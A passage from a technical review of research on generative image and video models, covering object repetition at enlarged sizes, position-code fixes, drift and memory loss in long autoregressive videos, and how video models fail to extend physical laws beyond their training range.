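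Widening the gaps in every convolution produced noisy backgrounds and doubled edges, because fine detail depends on adjacent cells. He and colleagues therefore widened the gaps only in the deeper layers and the noisier steps, where the layout forms. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this lowered FID from 29.89 to 20.88 at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At 2,048 by 2,048, FID fell from 104.70 to 59.40, a large improvement but still a poor result.

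Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) offered a rival account in *HiDiffusion*. They found the duplicates in the deep-layer activations of the same kind of network before they appeared in the picture. Their remedy shrinks the grid instead of widening the windows. At 1,024 pixels, the network normally halves the latent grid from 128 cells per side to 64 before the deeper layers, which received a grid of 32 in training. Shrinking the full grid by a factor of four restores the 32.

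This removed the duplicates but blurred the details, so the method switches back to the normal network at some point between steps 20 and 40 of 50. FID for captioned scenes in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 38.21 to 21.36. I don't think the two studies really conflict. Wider windows on a large grid and ordinary windows on a shrunken grid both let the deep layers cover the same share of the picture as in training, so the success of either method is consistent with both explanations.

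### Position codes in transformer models

Newer generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, which are transformers, also repeat objects. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *UltraImage*, ran both models beyond their training sizes and found repeated objects and blurred pictures. Attention already connects every patch with every other, so the limited reach of convolutions can't be the only cause of repetition, and enlarging the receptive field can't help here. Newer remedies instead adjust the codes that tell the network where each patch is.

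Attention by itself takes no account of order, so a transformer needs such codes. The usual kind is the rotary position embedding, which *SEGA* (2026), a recent method for enlarging pictures, sets out for FLUX and Qwen. It groups the numbers that describe a patch into pairs and treats each pair as the hand of a clock. For a patch at position n, hand d turns by the angle n·θ_d, where

θ_d = 10,000^(−2d/D)

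and D is the quantity of numbers in the code. When attention compares two patches, only the difference between their angles counts, so the result depends on how far apart they are. Pictures have one set of hands for height and another for width.

Every hand returns to its starting point after 2π/θ_d patches. If D is 56, the fastest hand takes about six patches, the tenth fastest about 121 and the slowest about 45,000. In a model trained on pictures 120 patches wide, the tenth hand goes round almost exactly once. In a picture 240 patches wide it goes round twice, so patches 121 positions apart get the same reading from it.

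The slower hands still distinguish those two patches, so repetition is not inevitable. Zhao and colleagues slowed the hands one at a time to see which ones mattered. Slowing a fast hand blurred the texture but left the layout alone, and slowing a very slow one changed almost nothing. Slowing the hand whose period was closest to the training size removed the repetition. The networks evidently relied on that hand for the overall layout, probably because it was the slowest one that still completed a full turn within a training picture.

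To prevent the repetition, the sampler sets this hand's speed to 2π divided by the new width, so it makes one turn across the larger picture. In Qwen-Image a weaker repetition remained, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to training on pictures of several sizes. They corrected more hands until it was gone. Slowing all the hands equally would also prevent repetition, but it would blur the picture. *DyPE* (2025) likewise describes an approach that gets large-scale content right but loses fine detail.

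The remaining blur comes instead from attention, which divides a fixed total of weight among all patches. A larger picture has more patches, so a relevant one gets a smaller share. If one patch gets a thousand times as much weight as any other, it receives about 20 per cent of the total among 4,096 patches, but only about 6 per cent among 16,384. The rest goes to an average of all the other patches.

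Multiplying the attention scores by 1.1 before the weights are computed brought back detail, but at 1.2 distant parts of the picture no longer fitted together. A transformer layer runs many attention calculations, some concentrated on nearby patches and others spread over the whole picture. Zhao and colleagues sharpen the concentrated ones more than the spread-out ones. They report pictures of up to 6,000 by 6,000 pixels from a version of Qwen-Image trained at 1,328. The method needs no retraining, but the result at the largest size comes from its inventors, not from an independent test.

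A third leg or a second head in an oversized picture can have at least two causes, depending on the type of network. Developers can avoid the problem by training on larger pictures or by using a separate model to enlarge finished ones. Users should rarely see it in products that offer only the sizes the model was trained on.

### Clips longer than any in training

Video models that generate a whole clip at once also encode position in time, using rotations at different speeds. Training on long clips takes a lot of compute, so developers set a maximum length, which is 49 frames for the open model CogVideoX-5B. *RIFLEx* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this model and HunyuanVideo on clips twice the trained length.

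If the position codes continue past the last trained frame, the action starts again from the beginning. If the sampler compresses the codes to fit twice as many frames into the trained range, the clip stops looping but plays in slow motion, the equivalent in time of the blur in enlarged pictures. Neighbouring frames then have codes half as far apart as in training, so the model draws them as if half as much time had passed. A gymnast, for example, moves half as far between one frame and the next.

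A fault like this is easy to miss when checking single frames, because each frame can be flawless even if the clip loops or a somersault takes twice as long as it should.

To see what each frequency component of the position encoding does, the researchers retrained CogVideoX with only some components active. Fast components produced rapid movement and early repetition, and slow ones produced sluggish movement. The researchers then noted the frame at which ordinary overlong clips began to repeat and picked the component with the closest period. It was the same component in different clips from the same model, but it differed between the two models. Slowing this component so that it needed the whole new clip to complete one cycle stopped the looping and left the speed of movement intact. This result is the evidence that the component causes the looping, since the matching period was how they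 chose it and proves little by itself.

The correction worked at double length without any further training, extending HunyuanVideo's clips from 129 frames to 261. It failed at triple length because the hand's movement was then too different from what the network had learned. Brief further training on 20,000 clips of the original length fixed this, using one 50,000th of the original computation. The network could evidently learn to read the slower hand without training on longer clips.

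*UltraImage*, whose lead author also led this study, later applied the idea to still images. Zhao and colleagues extended videos to at most three times the trained length, which with HunyuanVideo would be fewer than 400 frames, or about 16 seconds at 24 frames a second. Much longer videos usually come from models that generate one stretch after another from their own earlier frames. These models don't need position codes beyond the trained range, but they are prone to drift.

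## Long videos: accumulating errors and things that change out of view

Autoregressive video models generate video in short chunks. In research models built on the open generator Wan2.1, a chunk usually lasts about three quarters of a second, so a 50-second video takes nearly 70 of them. Over that many chunks, the picture can gradually lose its colour balance, its detail and eventually its subject, which is called drift. A video that stays sharp can still contain errors, such as a blue mug that leaves the picture and comes back red. This kind of error has a different cause, so a model that no longer drifts can still make it.

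### How small errors grow

Developers often train these models by teacher forcing, in which the network denoises each chunk with the real preceding footage as context. This causes exposure bias, because the network has to continue from its own output when it generates a video. If one chunk comes out slightly too saturated, the context is unlike the footage used in training, so the next chunk tends to come out a little worse and then becomes part of the context too.

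A simple recursion shows when such errors get out of hand. Let e_k be the error after k chunks. Suppose that each new chunk adds an error of 0.01 and carries over the existing error multiplied by a:

e_(k+1) = a·e_k + 0.01

If the error starts at zero and a = 1.05, it reaches about 26 after 100 chunks. If a = 0.95, it never exceeds 0.2, because at that level the network removes 5 per cent of the error with each chunk, or 0.01, and adds the same amount. After 14 chunks, or about ten seconds, the errors are only 0.20 and 0.10, so a short test can easily miss the difference.

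Halving the fresh error to 0.005 hardly helps the first model, which then takes 114 chunks instead of 100 to reach the same error. More accurate frames delay the collapse by about ten seconds, whereas an a below 1 prevents it. (The recursion is a caricature. Real errors have many components, and a colour can only become so saturated.)

If handovers between chunks cause the damage, more handovers should cause more of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, generated five-second videos either in chunks of three compressed frames or one compressed frame at a time, which triples the number of handovers. They scored the videos with VBench, an automatic set of quality tests. With the switch from chunks to single frames, the score of a model trained with real footage as context fell from 82.3 to 78.1, and that of a model trained with noisy real footage fell from 82.8 to 80.6. A model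 trained with its own output as context scored 84.3 with both methods. All three models used four denoising steps and the same type of loss, so the context used in training is the most likely explanation for the difference.

The networks can produce clean pictures. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran the same network in two ways. It produced a five-second clip clean enough to serve as a training reference when it denoised all the frames together, but the quality collapsed within seconds when it worked chunk by chunk from its own output.

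### Measuring the decline

Wang and colleagues report a measure called Δ-drift. They rate the frames with MUSIQ, a network that scores the technical quality of single images, and subtract the whole video's average score from the average for its first fifth. A positive value means the video got worse. On 50-second videos from 128 prompts, their version of Wan2.1 scored +11.27 before any correction. A version ten times as large scored +15.65 on a smaller set of 32 prompts. The two scores are hard to compare because the prompts differed, but the larger model clearly still drifted.

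The measure understates early collapse. Suppose a video's frames score 70 until it collapses and 40 afterwards. If it collapses halfway through, the first fifth averages 70, the whole video averages 55, and the drift is 15. If it collapses after a twentieth of its length, the first fifth averages 47.5, the whole video averages 41.5, and the drift is 6, although the video is much worse. The uncorrected model showed a similar effect. Its Δ-drift fell from +13.17 over the first 30 seconds to +11.27 over the full 50, even though its average quality also fell, from 47.4 to 44.8.

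A frozen video would have no drift either, so the figure also needs a check on movement.

### Finding the right continuation for a wrong past

The obvious remedy is to train the network on its own imperfect output, but ordinary training compares the network's estimate with the real next frame, and a generated video has none. If the network has invented a street and drawn it too yellow, no footage shows how that street should continue. The main remedies differ in what they use in place of the real next frame.

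Self Forcing doesn't need a correct continuation. During training, the network generates a complete five-second video chunk by chunk, and the loss measures how far such videos as a group differ from realistic ones. In one version, a large pretrained model supplies the score of realistic videos, and a second network, continually trained on the generator's output, supplies the score of generated ones. The difference between the two scores gives the direction in which the generated video should change. A gradual yellowing would show up in this comparison because realistic videos don't turn yellow.

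The loss covers only the length of the training videos, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still declines in much longer videos. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Self Forcing's visual score fell from 67.1 in the first five seconds to 63.0 between the tenth and fifteenth seconds.

Guo and colleagues train the network to predict the real next frame from real earlier frames that they have damaged just enough to resemble generated footage. To damage a frame, they add noise to it and have the network, as trained so far, remove the noise. They then use the result as context for damaging the next frame in the same way. Because the damaged frames still recognisably show the same scene, the real next frame remains a sensible target.

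The amount of noise to add is a compromise. With very little, the damaged frames are almost identical to the real ones, and errors accumulate as they do under teacher forcing. With a lot, the damaged past no longer matches the real continuation well, so the network learns to depart from its context and the content starts to stray. With a moderate amount, Guo and colleagues report that errors level off instead of compounding, as in the recursion with a below 1. The visual score of their 15-second videos fell only from 64.7 in the first five seconds to 64.0 in the last five. Their model was trained on 15-second videos and Self Forcing on five-second ones, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the method.

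Adding random noise to the past frames takes less compute than simulating errors but is less effective. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, it gave a visual score of 61.9, against 64.3 for simulated errors. Adding noise during generation doesn't seem to help. *BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised drift on 50-second videos from 7.34 to 12.27, and Wang and colleagues found no improvement from it. This is probably because the graininess that noise adds is not much like the gradual oversaturation that occurs in long videos.

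Po and colleagues get their targets by playing videos backwards. Starting from real footage, their model generates a five-second video that gradually deteriorates. In reverse, the video begins with poor frames and gradually recovers, ending with real ones. They add to the caption that the video is in reverse and apply the loss only to the last three of the seven chunks, so that the network learns to continue from the poor frames but not to produce them.

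The first round of this increased the drift in image quality from 7.34 to 11.83, and the pictures went from too saturated to too pale. The second round, which added videos with the new errors, reduced the drift to 5.92, and the third reduced it to 3.57. The improvement depends on collecting new errors, because each correction changes the errors the model makes.

The method also assumes that a reversed video is still plausible. That is reasonable for a person walking, who could also walk backwards, but not for milk being poured, which would rise from the glass into the jug. The caption lets the network treat such scenes as a separate case, but Po and colleagues don't test whether backward motion carries over into ordinary videos.

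### How much of the error is predictable

A fixed correction can remove an error only if the error is much the same each time. Wang and colleagues measured this directly. They took a partly denoised chunk and ran the network on it twice, once with a clean history and once with a drifted one. Since nothing else differed, the gap between the two predictions had to come from the history. They repeated the measurement with different noise seeds and calculated

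systematic share = ‖average gap‖² / (‖average gap‖² + variance of the gap)

If a single number had gaps of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 for four seeds, the average would be 1, the variance 0.025 and the systematic share about 98 per cent. For three video models, the share was between 89 and 99 per cent, and typically about 95 per cent, so a drifted history has largely the same effect whatever the noise. This doesn't by itself show that different scenes drift in the same way, but a correction trained on a few hundred clips worked on new prompts, which is better evidence that they do.

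Their corrector is a set of additional weights, equal to 0.4 per cent of the original network. It learns to turn the network's prediction from a drifted history into the one it would make from a clean history. The researchers then generate new videos with the corrector switched on, add them to the training set, and penalise errors that a corrected chunk causes in the next chunk. Training takes about a day on one GPU, and the corrector can be merged into the network so that generation needs no extra computation.

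The table gives results for 50-second videos from the same 128 prompts. SkyReels-V2 is another open autoregressive model, from Skywork AI. The last column measures how similar the final fifth of each video is to its opening, using a network that recognises image content. Higher values mean greater similarity.

| Model | Average image quality | Δ-drift | Similarity to opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8 | +11.27 | 0.34 |
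| Clean Forcing, no real video | 66.9 | +1.65 | 0.68 |
| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | 67.0 | −0.16 | 0.80 |
| Self Forcing | 69.3 | +1.08 | 0.49 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 61.5 | +1.00 | 0.70 |

With 40 real clips, the corrected model shows no measurable decline. Without them, it does about as well as Self Forcing and SkyReels-V2, whose developers trained whole networks at far greater expense. Its drift is also lower than the 3.57 from Po and colleagues' third round, but they used a different starting model and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

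Human viewers were less impressed by the stability of these videos than their Δ-drift scores would lead one to expect. Wang and colleagues showed 33 people the last ten seconds of pairs of videos. Viewers preferred the version with 40 real clips to Self Forcing in 84 per cent of overall judgements, but had no clear preference on stability. They judged SkyReels-V2 more stable than the 40-clip version in 79 per cent of comparisons, even though its Δ-drift is higher. Its higher frame rate may have helped. The corrected videos also pulse slightly in brightness with each chunk, which barely affects an average of single-frame scores.

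The last column of the table shows another drawback. Corrected scenes tend to stay close to their opening, perhaps because many of the clean references were five-second clips in which little changes. Drift was also low in the half of the videos that changed most, so the low drift isn't just a result of scenes changing little. When the researchers tried to encourage change by training with access to future frames, the scenes progressed further, but the videos became blurred, probably because the network averaged over the many futures that fit the same past.

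The corrector also failed on one model, Self Forcing's own network, where it lowered average quality from 69.3 to 47.5 and raised Δ-drift from +1.08 to +8.3. The history-induced gap in that network was about ten times smaller and less systematic, so even small errors in the correction could outweigh the benefit.

Exposure bias isn't the only cause of decline. *Trajectory Forcing* cites earlier studies in which colours shifted and pictures blurred even after training had removed that bias.

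Existing methods give the network only the finished version of each past chunk. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) proposes also using the intermediate stages of denoising. Such causes are also consistent with the recursion, since a network can add new errors or amplify old ones for reasons unrelated to its training context.

### What remains of an object that has left the picture

Suppose the camera turns away from a table with a blue mug on it and returns eight seconds later. To draw the same mug, the network needs information from its cache, which stores what the attention layers computed for earlier frames. Keeping every entry would make each new chunk slower to generate than the last, so many models discard the oldest ones. The cache in Wang and colleagues' experiments holds 21 compressed frames, or about five seconds of video.

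By the time the camera returns, every frame that showed the mug has left the cache. Later entries may contain faint traces of the mug, because the network computed them while those frames were still in the cache, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that these traces include its colour. If the prompt mentions only "a mug" and ten colours are equally likely, the mug comes back blue one time in ten. The other nine times its colour is wrong, even if every frame looks realistic.

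A better denoiser doesn't solve this. If the information that reaches the network doesn't include the colour, blue is no more probable than red, even for a perfect model. As in reversion, something plausible replaces the right thing, but here the user may have asked for nothing unusual.

The remedies for drift don't supply the missing information either. A loss on five-second videos can't penalise a mug that changes during an eight-second absence, because no training video is long enough to contain that absence. Δ-drift also can't detect the change, because MUSIQ scores a sharp red mug as highly as a sharp blue one. A test has to compare the object before and after its absence to catch the error.

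Models that denoise a whole clip together, such as Sora, have an advantage here because attention can directly connect the frames before something leaves view with those after it returns. But the photographer's twin in the gymnastics clip suggests that the network doesn't always use this connection. The advantage is also limited to a single clip, because a continuation has only the frames that the system passes on.

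Some things should keep changing while they are out of view, such as the liquid level in a mug that someone is filling, a burning candle or a ball rolling behind a sofa. The network would need to update its record of them as well as remember how they looked.

An object's state can also change incorrectly in plain view, even when the frames look good. Guo and colleagues show a video from LongLive, a model related to Self Forcing, in which someone pours milk into a glass without stopping, but the milk level rises and then falls. They attribute the error to LongLive's training. A teacher network that could see future frames trained the model on short excerpts, which they say made the appearance of each excerpt count for more than the order of events. In their own model's video, the glass fills steadily. This is a single example chosen by the developers of a competing method, so it can't show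 how often either model makes the mistake.

### Longer memories also keep the errors

Keeping every past frame in the cache can make drift worse. Wang and colleagues tested this on Causal Forcing, an independently trained model, with 16 prompts and 50-second videos. The usual five-second cache gave a Δ-drift of +11.07, and a full cache gave +16.34. The full cache also raised the similarity between the end of the video and its opening from 0.25 to 0.45. The model therefore retained more of the original scene and more of the accumulated errors. However, the test used few prompts, and a cache much longer than the training videos also differs from the training data, so the extra drift may not all come from errors stored in the cache.

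A more selective memory did better. When the cache permanently kept the first chunk along with the most recent ones, drift fell to +8.48. When half the cache was reserved for the opening, drift fell to +5.29 and the similarity rose to 0.66. The opening frames are good ones to keep because they are the least damaged, but they contain no information about a mug that first appears in the twentieth second and disappears in the twenty-fifth.

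In Guo and colleagues' method, the network compares each patch of the new frame with a summary of every earlier frame and attends only to the best matches. When the camera returns to the table, patches of tabletop could in principle retrieve the earlier frames that showed it, however old they are. Using five of 20 past frames gave nearly the same quality as using all 20. Selecting a single frame this way kept a fish's appearance more consistent than always using the latest frame.

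The fish example is encouraging, but it doesn't test a long absence. In practice, the method mostly selected the first and most recent frames, especially when it could select only one, so an object from the middle of the video might still be lost. Matching also depends on resemblance, and if the camera returns from the other side of the room, the new view may have little in common with the frames that contain the needed information.

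Discarding old frames causes its own problems if the model wasn't trained with those frames missing. Huang and colleagues found that their videos flickered badly once the first frame had left the cache. The encoder compresses that frame differently from the rest, and every training video had included it. They fixed the flicker by training the network to denoise the last chunk without seeing the first.

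Another approach removes parts of the cache that may contain errors. *TokenTrim* (Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues, 2026) averages each chunk over time and measures how much each position in the picture has changed since the previous chunk. If the largest changes are more than two standard deviations above their usual level, it deletes those positions from the cache and generates the chunk again. The method needs no retraining, and viewers preferred the results when the researchers applied it to Self Forcing and a similar model. Part of the gain may come from a separate technique that steadies the first chunk.

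This rule catches sudden damage better than slow decay, since a picture that yellows by the same small amount in every chunk never exceeds its usual level of change. The rule could also harm the memory of hidden objects. When a person steps behind a pillar, the positions where she stood change abruptly. If the change is large enough to trigger the rule, the method deletes the part of the record that shows what she looked like. Shaulov and colleagues argue that moderate camera movement produces smooth changes that look different from damage, but this argument doesn't cover abrupt disappearances.

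Correcting errors and preserving details are hard to combine because the network can't tell from a frame alone which oddities are errors. A chip in the mug's rim might be a fault in the last frame, which the network should repair, or a feature of the scene, which it should keep. Training that makes a network better at restoring typical pictures may therefore also make it more likely to repair a real chip. Such a repair is one form of the wandering content that Guo and colleagues saw when they damaged the training history too heavily.

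The problem matters most in interactive world models, where the system generates the view as a user steers the camera or a character. The user decides when to look away and for how long, so the developer can't choose a clip length that avoids the problem. Camera movement also seems to cause drift. In HY-WorldPlay, one such model, Wang and colleagues found no drift while the camera stood still, but a Δ-drift of +1.70 in the videos they went on to correct. Their corrector removed about half of it. A moving camera keeps revealing areas that the network has to generate from scratch, which creates more opportunities for error.

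A system can also store the scene outside the network, as a three-dimensional map of surfaces and their colours. When the camera returns, the system projects the stored surfaces into the new view and gives the result to the network as a guide. The mug then stays blue and in place, whether the camera was away for eight seconds or eight minutes. But the map preserves any mistakes in the generated frames it was built from, and an error in the estimated camera position can put a second mug beside the first. The map also has no information about surfaces the camera has never shown. Moving things are harder still, because the map stores them where they were last seen. If a dog was running across the room when the camera turned away, it reappears in the same place, in mid-stride.

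## Motion and physical laws outside familiar cases

A video model has to estimate how far a running dog would have gone while out of view to show it in the right place when it reappears. The model could apply a rule, such as distance equals speed times time, or it could imitate similar clips from its training data. Both methods give much the same result for familiar movements. For a movement unlike any in training, the rule still works, but imitation can fail because even the most similar clip shows a different movement.

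### Balls inside and outside the trained range

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests video models trained from scratch on simulated balls. Each video lasts 3.2 seconds and shows a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it falls. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generates the remaining 29. A program measures the speed of each ball in the generated frames, and the error is the average difference from the correct speed.

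The training videos showed balls in a limited range of sizes moving at 1 to 4 units per second in a picture 10 units wide. Kang and colleagues tested the models under three conditions. In-range tests used new examples within the trained ranges. Out-of-range tests used balls that were slower (0 to 0.8), faster (4.5 to 6), smaller or larger than those in training. Combination tests, in a different simulator, used familiar objects that had not appeared together in training.

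The models had between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the training sets contained 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Within the trained range, larger models and larger training sets both reduced the error. For a ball at constant speed, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and training set to 0.012 for the largest. The measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on perfect videos, so there was almost no room left for improvement.

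Outside the range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error of 0.012 inside the range. If the error were always in the same direction, the ball would finish 1.2 units from its correct position, or an eighth of the picture's width. With the smaller error, it would be less than half a pixel off. More training data did not consistently reduce the error outside the range. A model with 89.5 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better.

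The law that these models failed to extend is very simple, since the ball moves the same distance in every frame. But a restricted version of the law fits the training data equally well. For example, "continue at the speed shown" and "continue at the speed shown, but never slower than 1 or faster than 4" both fit all 3 million videos perfectly, and both would fit any further videos from the same range. Something other than the data would have to make the network favour the general rule, and evidently nothing does.

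Earlier training on real footage didn't solve the problem either. Kang and colleagues took Stable Video Diffusion, an open model trained on internet video, and trained it further on the moving balls. Its error was 0.051 within the range and 0.908 outside it. Correct videos passed through the model's encoder and decoder almost unchanged, so the compression into latent frames did not cause the error. In a separate experiment on collisions, the researchers supplied the balls' initial states as numbers or as a written description, along with the frames. Adding the numbers raised out-of-range errors slightly, and adding the description raised them considerably.

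### New combinations of familiar objects

For the combination tests, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as a jar, a bar or a group of fixed balls. Everything started at rest, then fell and collided. Kang and colleagues kept ten of the 70 possible sets of four kinds for testing and trained their 456-million-parameter model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos for each set. Ten people then watched 100 generated videos of the ten test sets and judged, on first impression, whether the motion obeyed physical laws.

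With 6 training sets, 67 per cent of the videos of sets that the model had not trained on were judged abnormal. This fell to 18 per cent with 30 training sets and 10 per cent with 60. For new videos of sets that the model had trained on, the rate stayed at 2 or 3 per cent. Model size also mattered, since 24 per cent of the videos from the smaller, 89.5-million-parameter model were still abnormal after training on all 60 sets.

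The number of videos grew along with the number of sets, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. Variety is more likely the cause, because extra videos from the same range hadn't helped with balls outside it. But the test with 60 sets is fairly easy. Any set of four shares three of its objects with 16 other sets. At most nine of those could be among the test sets, so for every test set, the model had trained on at least seven sets that differed by only one object. The viewers also judged only whether the motion looked right, not whether the objects ended up where the simulator put them.

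In one training set, either a blue square moved while a red ball stood still, or the ball bounced off a wall while the square stood still. The model could then generate both movements at once. Okawa and colleagues similarly found that an image model can combine properties it has learned separately. When the training data included bounces but none with a red ball, however, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. Kang and colleagues think the model was imitating similar collisions that had no red ball.

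### Imitating the nearest example

Their general explanation is case-based generalisation, in which the model handles a new case by imitating the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, the model trained on 200,000 videos of balls that were either slow (1 to 1.25) or fast (3.75 to 4), and was then shown three frames of a ball at a speed in between. It tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until its speed was close to one of the two trained ranges. This is the reverse of mode interpolation, because an input between the trained ranges leads to an output near one of them.

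When the gap was narrower, the model usually continued at the correct speed. Adding some speeds from inside the gap also helped, even with the same total number of videos. In collisions, the model coped well with a withheld block of speed combinations as long as trained combinations surrounded it. This is a milder test because each ball's speed still appeared in training, but paired with different speeds of the other ball.

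Another model, trained only on fast balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4, made slow balls move too fast when it had to continue videos of them. When the training videos also included mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball moving right occasionally turned round and moved left. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model took a mirrored video as its closest match. But a ball moving right at 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any of the balls moving left, so if this is case-based generalisation, the network must measure similarity by something other than velocity alone.

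The researchers examined similarity by putting two attributes in conflict. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it the opening frames of a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square as soon as the given frames ended, and a red square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. In similar experiments with other pairs, colour was the most stable attribute, followed by size, velocity and shape.

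Some priorities in this order are stronger than others. The model always kept colour over shape, but it usually kept both size and velocity, slightly favouring size at extreme values. When all the balls were red, so that colour could not conflict with another attribute, the model kept size and speed correct even in extreme cases. The order stayed the same when Kang and colleagues replaced the encoder with that of another video model, CogVideo.

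The researchers suspect that the order, in which colour wins over shape, reflects how many pixels have to change. A ball of radius 1 covers 3.14 units of area, and a square of the same width covers 4. Turning the ball into the square changes 0.86 units, while recolouring it changes all 3.14, nearly four times as much. To test this, they used a blue ball and a red ring, since turning a ring into a ball means filling its large empty centre. Colour no longer always won, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. The order therefore probably depends on the particular shapes and is not a fixed ranking inside the network.

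Kang and colleagues suggest that shape's low rank among the attributes may explain why general video generators struggle to preserve shapes. This could account for a gymnast whose limbs deform while her colours stay the same, but nobody has tested the explanation on such a model. Coloured disks also have only a few attributes, so when two conflict, the network has little other information to use.

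### Asking for a different gravity

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, tested finished generators instead: LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, all open models. They gave each model a starting picture and a prompt that stated a physical value, and then calculated the value that the generated motion implied. The height of a falling ball, for instance, follows

h = h_0 + v_0·t − g·t²/2

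where h_0 and v_0 are its starting height and upward speed. Fitting this curve to the tracked positions gives the gravity g. Five simple scenes provided six such values: gravity, the frequency and damping of a pendulum, the bounciness of a ball, the stiffness of a spring and the friction on a slope. On correct simulator videos, the recovered values were off by only 0.3 per cent on average.

Some of the requested values are common in ordinary footage (gravities from 5 to 15 metres per second squared, around the Earth's 9.8) and others are rare (such as the Moon's 1.6, or 25). Khanbayov and Kurban compared two accounts of what happens to rare requests. In prior reversion, a single default value θ_0 pulls the result towards itself:

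result = α·θ + (1−α)·θ_0

Here θ is the requested value, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the request. In case clamping, which they derive from Kang and colleagues' work, the result stops at the nearest edge of the familiar range. Suppose α is 0.2, the default is 9.8 and the familiar range is 5 to 15. A request for 25 gives 12.8 under prior reversion and 15 under case clamping, and a request for 1.6 gives 8.2 and 5, respectively.

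Requests within the familiar range also failed, although case clamping implies that they should succeed. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 whether the prompt requested 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another seed, it produced about 7.1 every time. The motion was smooth and fitted the curve closely, so each clip was coherent but showed the wrong gravity. Khanbayov and Kurban report that two of the three models, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter, settled on wrong values that depended on the seed and not on the request. In LTX-Video, the ball mostly stayed near its starting position, even when the prompt requested strong gravity like Jupiter's.

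Eight combinations of model and physical value had enough clips to compare the two accounts. In all eight, neither formula could predict the results for requests left out of the fit. This doesn't rule out the simplest form of prior reversion. If a model returned the Earth's gravity plus a little random error for every request, α would be zero and the remaining variation would be unrelated to the request. The comparison would then select neither formula, even though the model was returning a single default.

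A clear difference between seeds, such as 11.4 against 7.1, rules out a single default. For bouncing balls the difference is tiny. Whatever bounciness the prompt requested, CogVideoX produced values between 0.97 and 1.00, and DynamiCrafter between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means that the ball loses no speed in a bounce. The seed accounts for nearly all of this small variation, but in practice the results look much more like one shared default. Across the eight combinations, the seed accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in five and for 18 to 51 per cent in the other three.

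The seed's influence is plausible because the early sampling steps determine the coarse layout, which in a video includes an object's rough path. The noise could fix that path before a number in the prompt has any effect. But in the published procedure, the seed also sets the scene's initial condition, so clips with the same seed share a starting picture as well as noise. Some of the constancy could come from that picture.

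The prompts may also have been a poor way to specify gravity, since hardly any captions give it in metres per second squared. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to avoid this problem by giving DynamiCrafter both the first frame and a middle frame in which the ball's height depended on gravity. Every trackable clip then had a gravity close to zero. They could not run this version of the test on the other two models.

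The results are also limited because many clips could not be tracked. The researchers discarded clips that did not fit any curve well. In the familiar range, 20 per cent of LTX-Video's gravity clips passed, compared with 64 per cent of DynamiCrafter's and 80 per cent of CogVideoX's. The pendulum and spring clips were so short that the researchers could recover almost nothing from them. Ten of the 18 combinations of model and value had no trackable clips in the familiar range. Only five had enough to estimate how strongly the result responded to the request, and the researchers could rule out all but a small response only for LTX-Video's gravity. The other estimates were also close to zero or very imprecise, but with so few clips a modest response could have gone unnoticed.

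The scenes show a plain disk on a plain background, unlike most of the footage these models trained on. Newer versions of LTX-Video and CogVideoX also exist. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work by Thozhiyoor and colleagues (2026), who used photorealistic scenes with current generators and obtained usable motion more often. Objects in those videos fell too slowly, as if under a fixed gravity weaker than the Earth's. This resembles a single default more than a value set by the seed, so seed-determined physics may be specific to certain models or to very bare scenes.

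### Tests with real footage and newer models

Physics-IQ is the best-known test with real footage. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each event twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either up to the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, and generates the next five seconds.

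The score measures how closely a generated video matches what really happened, combining where movement occurs, when it occurs, how much there is and how closely the pixels agree. If the real and generated movements each cover 100 small areas of the picture and 60 of these coincide, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43 per cent. Two recordings of the same event never match perfectly, so Motamed and colleagues set the agreement between real recordings at 100 per cent. They tested models including the original Sora and Runway Gen 3, and the best reached 29.5 per cent. The models' scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

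A video can score low and still be physically plausible, because a pillow can crumple in more than one way. The domino test is clearer, since the dominoes beyond the duck should stay standing. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the 29.5 per cent score doesn't measure current products.

*Apple-π* (2026) includes more recent models and tries to locate where they fail. Its 400 cases cover ten kinds of problem in mechanics, from free fall to circular motion followed by a collision. The first frame shows relevant numbers, such as masses and speeds, next to the objects. In separate tasks, the model has to reproduce these numbers, isolate the objects, select and write out the right formula, show the scene at a given moment, and generate the whole motion. An AI judge scores the answers from 0 to 1, with direct comparisons to the correct positions or motion where possible.

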